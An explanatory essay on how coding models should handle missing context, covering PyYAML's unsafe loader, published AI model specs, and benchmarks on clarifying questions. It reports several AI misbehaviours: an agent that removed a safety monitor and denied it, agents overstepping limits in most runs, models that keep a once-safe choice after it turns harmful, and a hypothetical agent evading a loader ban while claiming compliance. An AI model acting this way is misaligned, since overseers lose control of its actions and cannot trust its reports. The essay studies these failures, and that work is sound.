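Rejecting JSON with repeated names is a good conservative default. If either of two programs rejects a request that contains repeated names, the programs can't act on different values. However, this also stops some harmless files from working, such as the editor's settings. Strictness protects less with XML, because two parsers can both accept a document and still read its structure differently. A model that writes the whole check can follow GitHub's advice and take every later value from the part it has verified. A model that writes only half of the check can state in an annotation that the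 other half must read the same part, with the same parser if possible.

### PyYAML and files that can run code

A parser can also be too permissive about what it builds from valid input. PyYAML is a Python library that reads YAML, another text format that programs often use for settings. Its `load` function used to build any Python object that a file described, and in doing so it could call any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Stricter grammar checks would not have helped, because such a file can be valid YAML.

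According to PyYAML's explanation of its later changes, the original author intended this so that the library would match `pickle`, Python's own format for saving objects, which has the same danger. The ability is useful in a program that saves its work and restores it later, and safe as long as nobody else can alter the file. On a website that accepts YAML files from visitors, it would let a visitor take control of the server. PyYAML always had a `safe_load` function that builds only ordinary data such as text, numbers and lists, and its manual always had a warning about `load` in bold type.

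In 2017 somebody nevertheless registered `load` as a vulnerability in the public catalogue. The maintainers then spent several years changing it. The dates below come from PyYAML's *CHANGES*, the project's own log, except for version 4.1, which the log leaves out:

| Version | Date | Effect of calling `yaml.load(text)` |
|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | 7 May 2006 | Builds any object and can run any function |
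| 4.1 | 26 June 2018, withdrawn two days later | Builds only ordinary data |
| 5.1 | 13 March 2019 | Gives a warning and uses a new loader meant to prevent files from running code |
| 5.3.1 | 18 March 2020 | As in 5.1, with a hole in the new loader closed |
| 5.4 | 19 January 2021 | As in 5.3.1, with a further hole closed |
| 6.0 | 13 October 2021 | Stops with an error, because the caller must name a loader |

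Gaynor (2018), in *CVE for PyYAML RCE-factory API*, told a security mailing list that PyYAML 4.1 had made `load` safe by default and moved the old behaviour to `danger_load`. The maintainers withdrew the release mainly because they couldn't build working packages for Windows. In *PyYAML 4.2 Release Plan*, ingydotnet (2018) then held back the safe default too, because it would affect "a ton of existing code". The maintainer also thought the name `danger_load` was misleading for programs that used it safely, and saw no emergency because `safe_load` had been available from the start.

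McVittie (2019) reported to the Linux distributor Debian, in *Bug#918890*, that the 4.1 change made the most obvious functions safe for untrusted data but would break any program that used them to save and restore Python objects.

Version 5.1 introduced `FullLoader` as a compromise, meant to read the whole YAML language without letting a file run code. Researchers kept finding ways around the restriction, and by July 2020 the maintainers were advising people to avoid `FullLoader` for the time being. Part of the difficulty was that `FullLoader` had to serve two groups with opposite needs, people who wanted Python objects from their own files and people who read files from strangers.

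Since version 6.0, a developer has had to choose between the loaders explicitly:

```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)    # ordinary data only
yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)  # the file can run code
```

Many programs stopped working after the release. A PyYAML maintainer replied that the error was deliberate, that programs had been showing warnings since version 5.1, and that switching to a much less capable default would have been just as disruptive. One user disagreed: "Breaking 100% of old code is worse than breaking 0.5%". The percentages were a guess, but the objection is a good one. `SafeLoader` stops with an error if a file asks for a Python object, so a safe default would have broken only the programs that needed such objects, and their developers would have seen why.

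PyYAML's required argument does help reviewers, who can now see in the call which loader a program uses. Go 1.22 instead made the choice between random number generators matter less.

Stating the choice does not ensure that developers choose well. Some avoided the decision by staying on PyYAML 5.4.1. In 2021, a commenter on ingydotnet's release plan suggested that PyYAML's slow progress had harmed other projects, linking to an article about the machine learning library TensorFlow. Another commenter replied that TensorFlow's code had called `unsafe_load` deliberately.

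A coding agent that updates an old program to PyYAML 6.0 faces the same decision when it gets the missing `Loader` error. If the project's tests contain only ordinary settings files, they will pass with either `SafeLoader` or `UnsafeLoader`. `SafeLoader` is the better choice if the agent can't find out who writes the files, because a program that needs Python objects will stop with an error a developer can act on.

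## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tell their models to do

A coding agent that finds no answer in the project's files can fall back on instructions from the company that trained it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, Anthropic a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft a draft code of conduct. These documents cover a model's behaviour in general, so the model has to infer what they require when it writes code for a random ID or a parser.

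### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. A few fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from the developer (a customer who builds a product on the model), and instructions from the user. Guidelines come last, and the model can set these defaults aside if the context suggests that the user wants something else.

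Under a root rule, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can" when the user's intent is unclear, and state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. This favours the cryptographic generator for the random ID, because `secrets.choice` suits both the chart and the reset link. The model could add that it had allowed for security uses.

OpenAI also wants the model to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users have the goals of "an average, reasonable human being". That assumption is enough to interpret the request for a login API but not the request for a random ID, because a reasonable person could want the ID for either a chart or a password reset link.

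Under a guideline on stating assumptions and asking questions, the model should weigh the damage a wrong guess would do against the time and effort of asking. If the damage would be small, the model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. For the random ID, a wrong guess would do little damage if the model chose the cryptographic generator but a lot if it chose the statistical one.

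Sometimes there is nobody to answer a model's question. Many developers reach OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI notes that the model then can't know whether there is a separate user, or what that user sees. Some programs also need output in a precise format. A script that saves each reply as a Python file would save a question too, and the file wouldn't run. OpenAI therefore tells the model to state its assumptions and go ahead, instead of asking, when it isn't talking to a person. If the reply may contain only code, the model can put its assumptions in a comment.

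ChatGPT cuts very long chats down to the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI warns that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Someone who mentioned the reset link in the first message could reasonably expect the model to know about it hours later.

The 2025 rules are more cautious for agents. If the user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. If it is still unsure, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and avoid significant risks that the user hasn't approved. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails. The model offers to archive them instead, so the user can recover any it shouldn't have touched.

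The same reasoning supports using `SafeLoader` when an old program moves to PyYAML 6.0, because nobody can undo the commands that a stranger's file has run through `UnsafeLoader`.

But OpenAI wrote these rules mainly for harm that an agent causes directly. Its examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files. A weak generator may do no harm until months later, when the program is in use. An agent that considered only its own edits could treat the choice of generator as harmless, since changing one line would reverse it. The rules lead to the safer generator only if the agent also considers how people may use the code.

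Another reason OpenAI gives for limiting questions is that users who are asked to approve every trivial step may start approving everything out of habit. The agent and the user should instead agree at the start on what the agent may do and when it must stop to ask, and that agreement should "resolve the most consequential uncertainties". An agent building a website could ask once which values protect accounts, rather than asking each time the code needs a random number.

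### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". A request whose context the model cannot see is one of these situations.

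In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The ranking of instructions is largely the same, and the model should still follow the letter and spirit of a request. By Mowshowitz's account, it should cover every possible meaning of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. One function with a cryptographic generator covers both uses of the random ID, but a parser can't both accept and reject a file with repeated names, so the model would have to offer two versions or ask.

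A new part of the Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises it as using such evidence without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. If the model has a memory that the user runs an online shop, the code is more likely to be for a reset link. But the same user might need a chart of last month's sales, so the memory isn't enough to choose the generator.

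The update also comes closer to covering harm that appears only when people run the code. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. A predictable reset link would meet neither standard, since OWASP's guidance requires a cryptographic generator. Under the new wording, the model must still decide whether a reset link is a foreseeable use of a function that returns a random ID.

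OpenAI retired most of its detailed advice on style and expanded its guidance on side effects. It also moved the main rule on side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but cites an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. One part of the guidance remains at root level and says the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary. A model must therefore take the same care with a coding request that it suspects is only an exercise.

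The update also dropped a distinction that is useful for thinking about insecure code. The 2025 Spec separated "misaligned goals", which included misunderstanding the task, from "execution errors", in which the model understood the task but made a mistake. These roughly match specification failures and capability failures. Asking a question could prevent a misunderstanding but not an execution error. The new Spec puts both under failures that originate with GPT, and Mowshowitz would have kept them separate.

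Mowshowitz also quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and let them decide. Silently using a cryptographic generator hardly conflicts with this, since the user still gets a random ID, but silently making a parser strict could, because the user may need the files that the parser now rejects.

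### Anthropic's advice to consider everyone who might be asking

Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that context and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Many people send similar messages, so Claude's reply works like a policy.

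Anthropic discusses uses the model can't see mainly in connection with misuse. Its guidance is that Claude should consider how severe the harm could be as well as how many people might cause it. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people. Claude can help with other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit is large.

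The people who ask for a random ID differ in their programs rather than their intentions, but the thought experiment still works. Suppose that 1,000 people send the request and 50 of them are building reset links. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic gives none for such a case. Each possible reply would affect the group differently:

| Reply | The 950 with harmless uses | The 50 with reset links |
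|---|---|---|
| Statistical generator, no comment | Get what they need | Get links that an attacker may predict |
| Cryptographic generator | Get what they need, slightly slower | Get unpredictable links |
| Question first | Must answer before they get code | Get unpredictable links if they answer correctly |
| Statistical generator with a warning | Get what they need, plus a line to read | Get unpredictable links only if they act on the warning |

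The cryptographic generator is the best choice for the group, even if only one person in the thousand is building a reset link, because nearly all the others lose almost nothing. The few who need repeatable numbers for a simulation would be worse off, but most of them would probably mention that need in the request.

The group of plausible senders also depends on the context. Many more of them are building reset links if the operator's system prompt describes a service for managing accounts than if it describes a tool for drawing charts. When there is no system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to assume it is probably being used through the API and to act as a good general collaborator for that audience. These users are often developers, whose code may well end up in a public product.

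Anthropic treats excessive caution as a harmful failure. Common forms it lists include adding needless caveats, citing unlikely harms and lecturing people who didn't ask. But it also wants Claude to share relevant information by default, unless there is a stronger reason not to, such as the information not being useful enough. A short comment saying that the ID is safe for reset links would probably meet both aims. Three paragraphs on password security would be a needless caveat for someone labelling the lines of a chart.

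Anthropic says that when Claude works alone on a long task, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should therefore look for ways to keep working, such as asking its question while it continues, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be most willing to stop just before a destructive action. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to ask when uncertain. An agent that reaches the random ID halfway through a long task could use the cryptographic generator, record the choice in a comment, and carry on.

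The constitution also limits unrequested changes. When Claude won't do a task in full, it may do part of it or suggest a safer route, but it shouldn't do something else unless the user asks. It mustn't deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise. More generally, a good professional stays within the assigned task and points out apparent mistakes, but leaves the decision to the person in charge.

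Choosing `secrets.choice` in a new function is within the task, since the user didn't specify a generator. The form-data flaw is harder to handle. Suppose a developer asks Claude to add request IDs to a server, and Claude notices that the server's form library draws its separators from the same generator the IDs would use. Claude should warn the developer that the IDs could reveal information about the separators. It could also prevent this by using a different generator for the IDs. Replacing the form library would go beyond the request.

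### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft released its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 and asked the public to comment on it. The 37-page document aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

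The draft therefore can't explain how Microsoft's existing models write code. One of them, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, is built into GitHub Copilot and the code editor VS Code, according to the website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*.

According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These priorities don't determine which generator a model should use for a random ID, because people stay in control either way.

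They matter more when a project has its own security rules. Suppose a company forbids `UnsafeLoader` without a reviewer's approval, and an agent working overnight finds that the program can't run without the loader. If the draft's principle covers such company rules, the agent should leave the task unfinished and report why, rather than write its own code to build the same Python objects and claim to have obeyed the ban.

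### Where the rules would lead to different code

For the random ID, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules lead to nearly the same reply. The model uses a cryptographic generator, perhaps with a brief note, and doesn't ask a question. Microsoft's priorities allow that reply but don't require it. All three companies also want people to make the final decision, so a user who hears about the danger and still wants the statistical generator for a simulation should get it.

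The replies could differ for a function that reads JSON. Python's standard `json` module accepts repeated names and keeps the last value, and rejecting them takes a few extra lines of code. OpenAI's 2025 rule for agents is to make an assumption that is acceptable in every plausible scenario. That favours rejecting repeated names, since an error message about a settings file is less serious than a user gaining an administrator's permissions.

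Anthropic's thought experiment depends more on who is asking. If almost everyone who sends the request is reading their own settings, the ordinary parser with a short note about repeated names might be best for the group. If the request mentions user accounts, the group of people sending it changes, and the strict version is better. The two companies' approaches differ in emphasis, because OpenAI also considers how likely a harm is, and Anthropic lets a rare harm decide the matter if it is severe enough.

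OpenAI and Microsoft might also differ on unattended work. OpenAI's guideline generally favours going ahead under stated assumptions when nobody can answer, while Microsoft's draft allows an agent to leave a task unfinished if the only way to finish it is to get around a rule. The two conflict only if a rule prevents the agent from finishing. If the agent only lacks information, the priority on human control could support either stopping or choosing a safe version that a person can review later.

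OpenAI and Anthropic leave much to the model's judgement. OpenAI doesn't define a trivial question, and Anthropic doesn't say how useful a caveat must be to justify its length. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

No published test appears to measure whether models follow the three companies' rules on missing information when they write code without knowing how it will be used. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes tests of general adherence to the Spec, which OpenAI ran around the time of an update in early 2025. The tests used prompts written by AI and reviewed by experts, covering both routine and complex situations, and early results showed improvement. OpenAI also ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users.

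OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

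## Do coding models ask when information is missing?

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to ask a clarifying question when a wrong guess would do enough damage. Researchers have tested whether coding models ask at all. They take a programming task with a known solution, remove facts from its description, and record whether the model asks for those facts or guesses.

### Bug reports without the details

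*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had reported in 12 Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that show whether a repair works, and human reviewers had confirmed that the reports were clear enough to act on. The researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise each report so vaguely that a coding agent couldn't solve the problem from the summary alone. One summary mentions a method that fails on a certain type of input but doesn't name the method.

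GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the full report, the developers' comments on it, and the names of the files to change. It answered questions from this material and replied "I don't have that information" to anything else. When Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method was failing, the simulated user named it.

The study measured three abilities in six models from 2024 and 2025: noticing that information was missing, asking useful questions, and using the answers.

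To measure whether agents noticed a gap, the researchers gave them either the full report or the summary, at random, and allowed them to ask questions. An agent that always asked, or never did, would be right about half the time. The instructions ranged from a neutral invitation to ask if anything was unclear to a warning that success depended on having every detail. This is how often each model made the right choice:

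| Model | Neutral instructions | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but with neutral instructions it asked no questions for 44% of the vague summaries. The strongest wording cut this to 18%, and the model rarely asked about complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 also asked about more than 90% of the complete reports, so its questions were not evidence that it had detected missing information. The models almost never asked questions unless the instructions mentioned them.

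For the other two abilities, the researchers told every agent that the user had hidden details and that it should ask for them. They estimated how much each agent learned by comparing numerical representations of its knowledge before and after the questions. Qwen 3 Coder learned the most, scoring 0.179, but asked an average of six questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with an average of four. Llama 3.1 asked fewer than three and scored 0.101, partly because its questions were too general. For example, it asked whether there were any known workarounds, which the simulated user didn't know.

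The Claude Sonnet models usually read the project first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They asked how the program should behave and how it failed, while Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know. Similarly, a user can probably say whether the random ID will go into a password-reset link, but asking "Do you need a cryptographic generator?" assumes that the user already understands the danger.

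Every model fixed more problems when it could ask than when it had only the summary, by as much as 74%. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Good questions weren't enough, though. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount from the user, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the problems and Haiku fixed 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the project for them even after getting the answer. It fixed 52% of the problems when it had the file names and 55% when it didn't.

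### Write the code or ask one question

An agent working on a large project can recover some missing facts by reading the code. To study questions without that help, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, used 419 short, self-contained programming puzzles. Two doctoral students deleted between one and three facts from each puzzle and sorted the resulting gaps into ten kinds:

| Kind of gap | A question that would fill it |
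|---|---|
| Terminology | What do the symbols in this grid mean? |
| Behaviour | Should the function change the original object or return a new one? |
| Edge cases | What should the program return if there is no solution? |
| Indices and ranges | Does the range include its endpoints? |
| Ordering and atomicity | Do the updates happen one at a time or all together? |
| Output format | Does each answer go on its own line? |
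| Comparison rules | Which of two items with equal scores comes first? |
| Units | Is the result in seconds or minutes? |
| Collection semantics | What makes an element of the collection "active"? |
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places should the program print? |

None of these kinds concerns the deployment context, so a model could get a perfect score without ever asking about it.

On each turn, the model had to either write the program or ask one question. GPT-4o judged whether the question matched a deleted fact. If it did, the model received that fact. Otherwise, the model received a reply that nothing was ambiguous on that point.

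The models' solve rates were 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower than with complete descriptions. GPT-5 fell from 52.5% to 41.1%, and Qwen3-235B from 47.5% to 27.7%. The models could ask questions throughout, so these losses remained after they had learned whatever they chose to ask about.

Most models asked too few questions when given puzzles with facts deleted. Solving a puzzle required 1.65 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Sonnet 4.5 asked even fewer when it reasoned at length before replying. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were unrelated to the deleted facts. Models also tended to stop after one good question. When one fact was missing, the best model asked for it 30% of the time, but when two were missing, no model asked for both more than 8% of the time.

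Some gaps were much easier to notice than others. Three models asked about every missing rule on numerical precision, although their identical scores suggest that there were only a few such cases. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules. This may be because whoever writes the code has to choose a format to print a decimal number, but can sort a list without thinking about ties. The random ID is more like the sorted list, because the code runs even if nobody has thought about attackers.

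The quality of models' questions can vary a lot. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a similar test, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama sorted the list by ID without asking.

Wrong guesses in ClarifyCodeBench led to programs that crashed, gave wrong answers or ran too slowly. Fang and colleagues describe one crash, on a puzzle about a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 instructions, each of which adds or removes one card. They deleted a sentence saying that there is always a card to remove, and the model wrote a program that started with no cards and crashed when it tried to remove one. But the deleted sentence follows from the rest of the puzzle, because 100 cards are enough for 100 removals.

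Their example of a wrong answer has the same weakness. The puzzle asks for the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions) that begins with given letters. The researchers deleted a sample in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model wrote a program that would return ABCCBA, even though the remaining text still asked for the shortest palindrome. In both examples the model could have worked out the answer without asking, so part of the measured loss probably comes from careless reading.

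*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the puzzles to newer models set to use little reasoning. GPT-5.5 asked for only 15% of the missing facts, Grok 4.5 for 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32%. GPT-5.5 was at least selective, since 59% of its questions were useful.

The researchers' own method raised GPT-5.5's share to 37%. The model lists many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each, and writes three programs for each answer. The method keeps a question only if the two groups of programs give consistently different outputs for the same input.

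This is a sensible way to choose questions about puzzles, but it would probably discard the question about the random ID. Whether a program uses `random.choice` or `secrets.choice`, it returns twenty random-looking characters that differ on every run, so there would be no consistent outputs to compare.

### Recognising which requests are ambiguous

A model that asks about everything will find every gap, but it will also ask many pointless questions. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones. They had a language model write four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 small programming tasks. The versions used a word with two meanings, unclear grammar, a phrase with two readings, or a description that left out a detail. For example, removing "duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3 could leave 1, 2, 3 or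 1, 3.

The researchers then asked models released between 2023 and January 2025 whether each request was ambiguous. About half of the requests that the models flagged as ambiguous were clear. Claude 3.5 caught nearly all the ambiguous ones, but only because it flagged almost every request.

Ambiguity reduced the share of correct programs by 7.2 percentage points on average. It also made models less consistent. On one set of tasks, two programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same ambiguous request behaved differently 28% of the time, compared with 14% for clear requests. The largest drop in correct programs was 32 points, also for GPT-4. Something other than ambiguity may have contributed to that drop, because GPT-4 lost a similar amount with all four types of ambiguity on those tasks, while no other model lost more than about 10 points.

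A person would not ask about some of the ambiguous requests either. One asks for the product of a number's digits, but the intended program multiplies only the odd digits, and nothing in the wording suggests this.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests a pair of agents in which one edits the code and the other follows its progress and looks for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair fixed 69.4% of vague versions of the SWE-bench Verified problems, while a single agent that did both jobs fixed 61.2%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, an agent that couldn't ask fixed 54.8%, and one given the full versions fixed 70.4%. The pair therefore made up nearly all of the loss caused by the missing information.

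The pair asked questions on 69% of the problems, about three each time. On the rest it did almost as well as the agent that couldn't ask, 76.9% against 77.6%, which suggests that it mostly stayed silent when it didn't need help. The same setup with another model, Kimi K2.6, also fixed 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of the problems and averaged nearly nine questions each time, a difference users would notice.

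The separate agent helped less with the ClarifyCodeBench puzzles, where Fang and colleagues found that it raised the share of missing facts GPT-5.5 asked about from 15% to only 20%. An agent working on a real project can discover that a fact is missing when its first attempt fails, but a short puzzle offers fewer such clues.

Some of the newest models may ask too often. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 349 requests from the message histories of 44 long projects. In 312 cases, the request and the earlier messages contained enough information to continue, and in 37 they didn't. Models had to either set out the updated requirements or ask a question. GPT-6 Astra correctly went ahead in 178 of the 312 cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 256. Some of the other cases may have been failed runs, but GPT-6 Astra probably also asked for information that was already in the messages.

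### What simulated users can't show

The simulated users in these tests always know the missing fact because the researchers took it from a complete description. Real users, such as the developers who had only installed ruby-saml, may not know the deployment context.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may also be more cooperative than real people, who can ignore a question or answer it without thinking. Real users' answers can also go out of date. If someone truthfully says that an ID is only a label but later uses it in a reset link, the code becomes unsafe even though the model asked the right question.

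The scoring is also a problem. These tests mostly check whether the finished code works, and both versions of the random ID function work, so a model would gain nothing by asking which one the user needed. ClarifyCodeBench would even lower a model's score for asking "Will this value protect an account?", because the question wouldn't match a deleted fact. That is fair for a puzzle with no accounts to protect, but it means a high score isn't evidence that a model asks about security.

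There seems to be no published test in which the user's answer decides whether the code is secure. The closest is *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji et al., 2026), which gave vague instructions to agents that maintain servers and other systems. In 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, the agent overstepped at least one limit on what it should do. Clues about how much damage a mistake could cause barely made the agents less likely to act. This is worrying because both OpenAI and Anthropic expect their models to consider the severity of a mistake. However, these agents could do damage immediately, unlike a model that picks a weak random number generator.

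The missing information can be valuable. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), giving a model the relevant security requirements raised the share of tasks that passed every security test from 44.1% to 78.0%, though the model didn't have to ask for them.

### Models that have the answer but don't use it

An answer helps only if the model acts on it. Wang and colleagues also had agents carry out 37 of their requests, with 30 minutes for each. The agents passed the tests for the requested change in 6.3% of runs when they worked from the message history, and in 9.0% when they had a correct written list of the requirements. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in making the change itself.

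Models can also leave out a requirement that they have already found. In one project, a client asked to move a connector on a circuit board. Claude Opus 5.5 recorded that the board needed eight mounting holes, then left them out of the updated requirements in the same reply. If a user says early in a project that certain IDs protect accounts, a model could leave that out too.

In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) studied a different failure, in which a model detects that the situation has changed but still makes its usual safe choice. They tested 12 models on 351 multiple-choice dilemmas, then added an update that made the normally safe option harmful. For example, waiting is usually a safe response to a suspicious program, but not if the program is encrypting a company's files.

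When a model first chose the safe option, it kept that choice after the update 32.4% of the time on average. The rate was 22.8% for GPT-5.4 and 43.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On common-sense questions with similar updates, the average was 15.1%.

Misunderstanding explains few of these failures. Choi and Kwon asked three models what the original choice would now lead to, and in 84.7% of the failures the model correctly predicted the harm. They also examined 121 written explanations of failures from 11 models. For 10 of the 11 models, every explanation took the update into account. About three quarters of the explanations rejected the newly correct type of action regardless of the circumstances.

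Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did not accept the update as true. This can be reasonable, because an attacker could invent an emergency to make a model do something dangerous. In a follow-up with seven models, the rate at which they kept the old choice rose from 25.0% to 44.4% when the instructions described the update as unverified. Describing it as verified lowered the rate only slightly, to 22.5%. Telling the models to re-evaluate which option was best lowered it to 19.9%.

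The dilemmas did not involve programming, so the rates may not apply to coding models. The equivalent mistake in coding would be keeping a conservative default after learning that it does harm. A model might insist on a strict parser even after a user explains that the parser stops a clinic from opening patients' records. Using a statistical random number generator after learning that the code creates password reset links would be a different mistake, because that generator was never the cautious choice.

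Choi and Kwon also wrote 24 technical cases, in which the update came from a monitoring tool or sensor. Models rarely stuck with the harmful choice here, perhaps because they gave more weight to a reading than to a written claim. A coding agent might likewise give more weight to a reset link it finds in the project than to a remark from the user, but Choi and Kwon didn't test this.

The researchers used the same cases to test filters that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Three filters that saw only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful ones. A language model that also saw the current situation caught all 24. The first three lacked the context they needed to judge the action, like a reviewer who sees `random_id` without the code that calls it.

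## Training models to ask, and how often Claude Code asks

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to save the user more trouble than the interruption causes. Eric Horvitz turned this idea into a calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

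Horvitz gives each choice two values between 0 and 1, one for a user who has the goal in question and one for a user who doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected value of a choice is:

*p* × (value if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the user doesn't)

The program should make the choice with the highest expected value.

The same calculation works for a coding model that has to write a parser. Let *p* be the probability that a program will use the parsed data to decide what someone may do. These values are invented for illustration:

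| Choice | Data controls permissions | Data is harmless | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a lenient parser | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Write a strict parser | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6*p* |

The lenient parser is worth nothing if it lets an attacker in. The strict one is worth 0.4 in a harmless program because it rejects some files the user needs. Asking leads to the right parser either way, but it is worth 0.9 because it takes some of the user's time and attention. If *p* is 30%, the lenient parser is worth 0.7 and the strict one 0.58, so the model should ask. It should write the lenient parser without asking if *p* is below 10%, and the strict one if *p* is above about 83%. These are Horvitz's two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and the other between asking and acting.

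For the random ID, the cautious version is almost as good even when security doesn't matter. Suppose the cryptographic generator is worth 1 for a reset link and 0.99 for a chart label. Asking is still worth 0.9, so under these assumptions the model should never ask about the ID. It should use the cryptographic generator unless *p* is below about 1%, when the statistical generator is better.

The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. If the user is busy and the penalty for asking is 0.4 instead of 0.1, asking about the parser is never the best choice. The model should then write the lenient version if *p* is below 37.5% and the strict version otherwise.

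Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. Users wanted more time with long messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user didn't reply to a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. Users could also set the two thresholds.

This requires an estimate of *p*. LookOut estimated it with a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier could keep learning from whether the user opened the calendar after reading a message. A coding model rarely gets that kind of feedback, because the conversation usually ends before anyone puts the random ID into a reset link.

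### Judging a question by what happens next

Companies train chat models partly by having raters compare several replies to the same message, then making the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions. A rater who sees only the next reply will often prefer a complete answer, even if it guesses what the user meant, because a question hasn't yet led to an answer.

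Their method judges a question by the answer it leads to. They used general-knowledge questions instead of code, and many of these had several correct answers depending on what the user meant. Training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote six possible clarifying questions, and another version of it wrote a direct answer.
2. A separate model played several users, each with a different expected answer in mind, and replied to every clarifying question.
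3. An answering model used each reply to produce a final answer.
4. The researchers ranked the questions and the direct answer by how many users got the answer they expected. In a tie, the direct answer won, to discourage needless questions.
5. Further training made the model more likely to write the higher-ranked responses.

They tested three small models using F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of expected answers it finds. Versions that always asked scored 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100, while versions trained with a scorer based on ordinary one-reply preferences scored 28.3 to 30.9.

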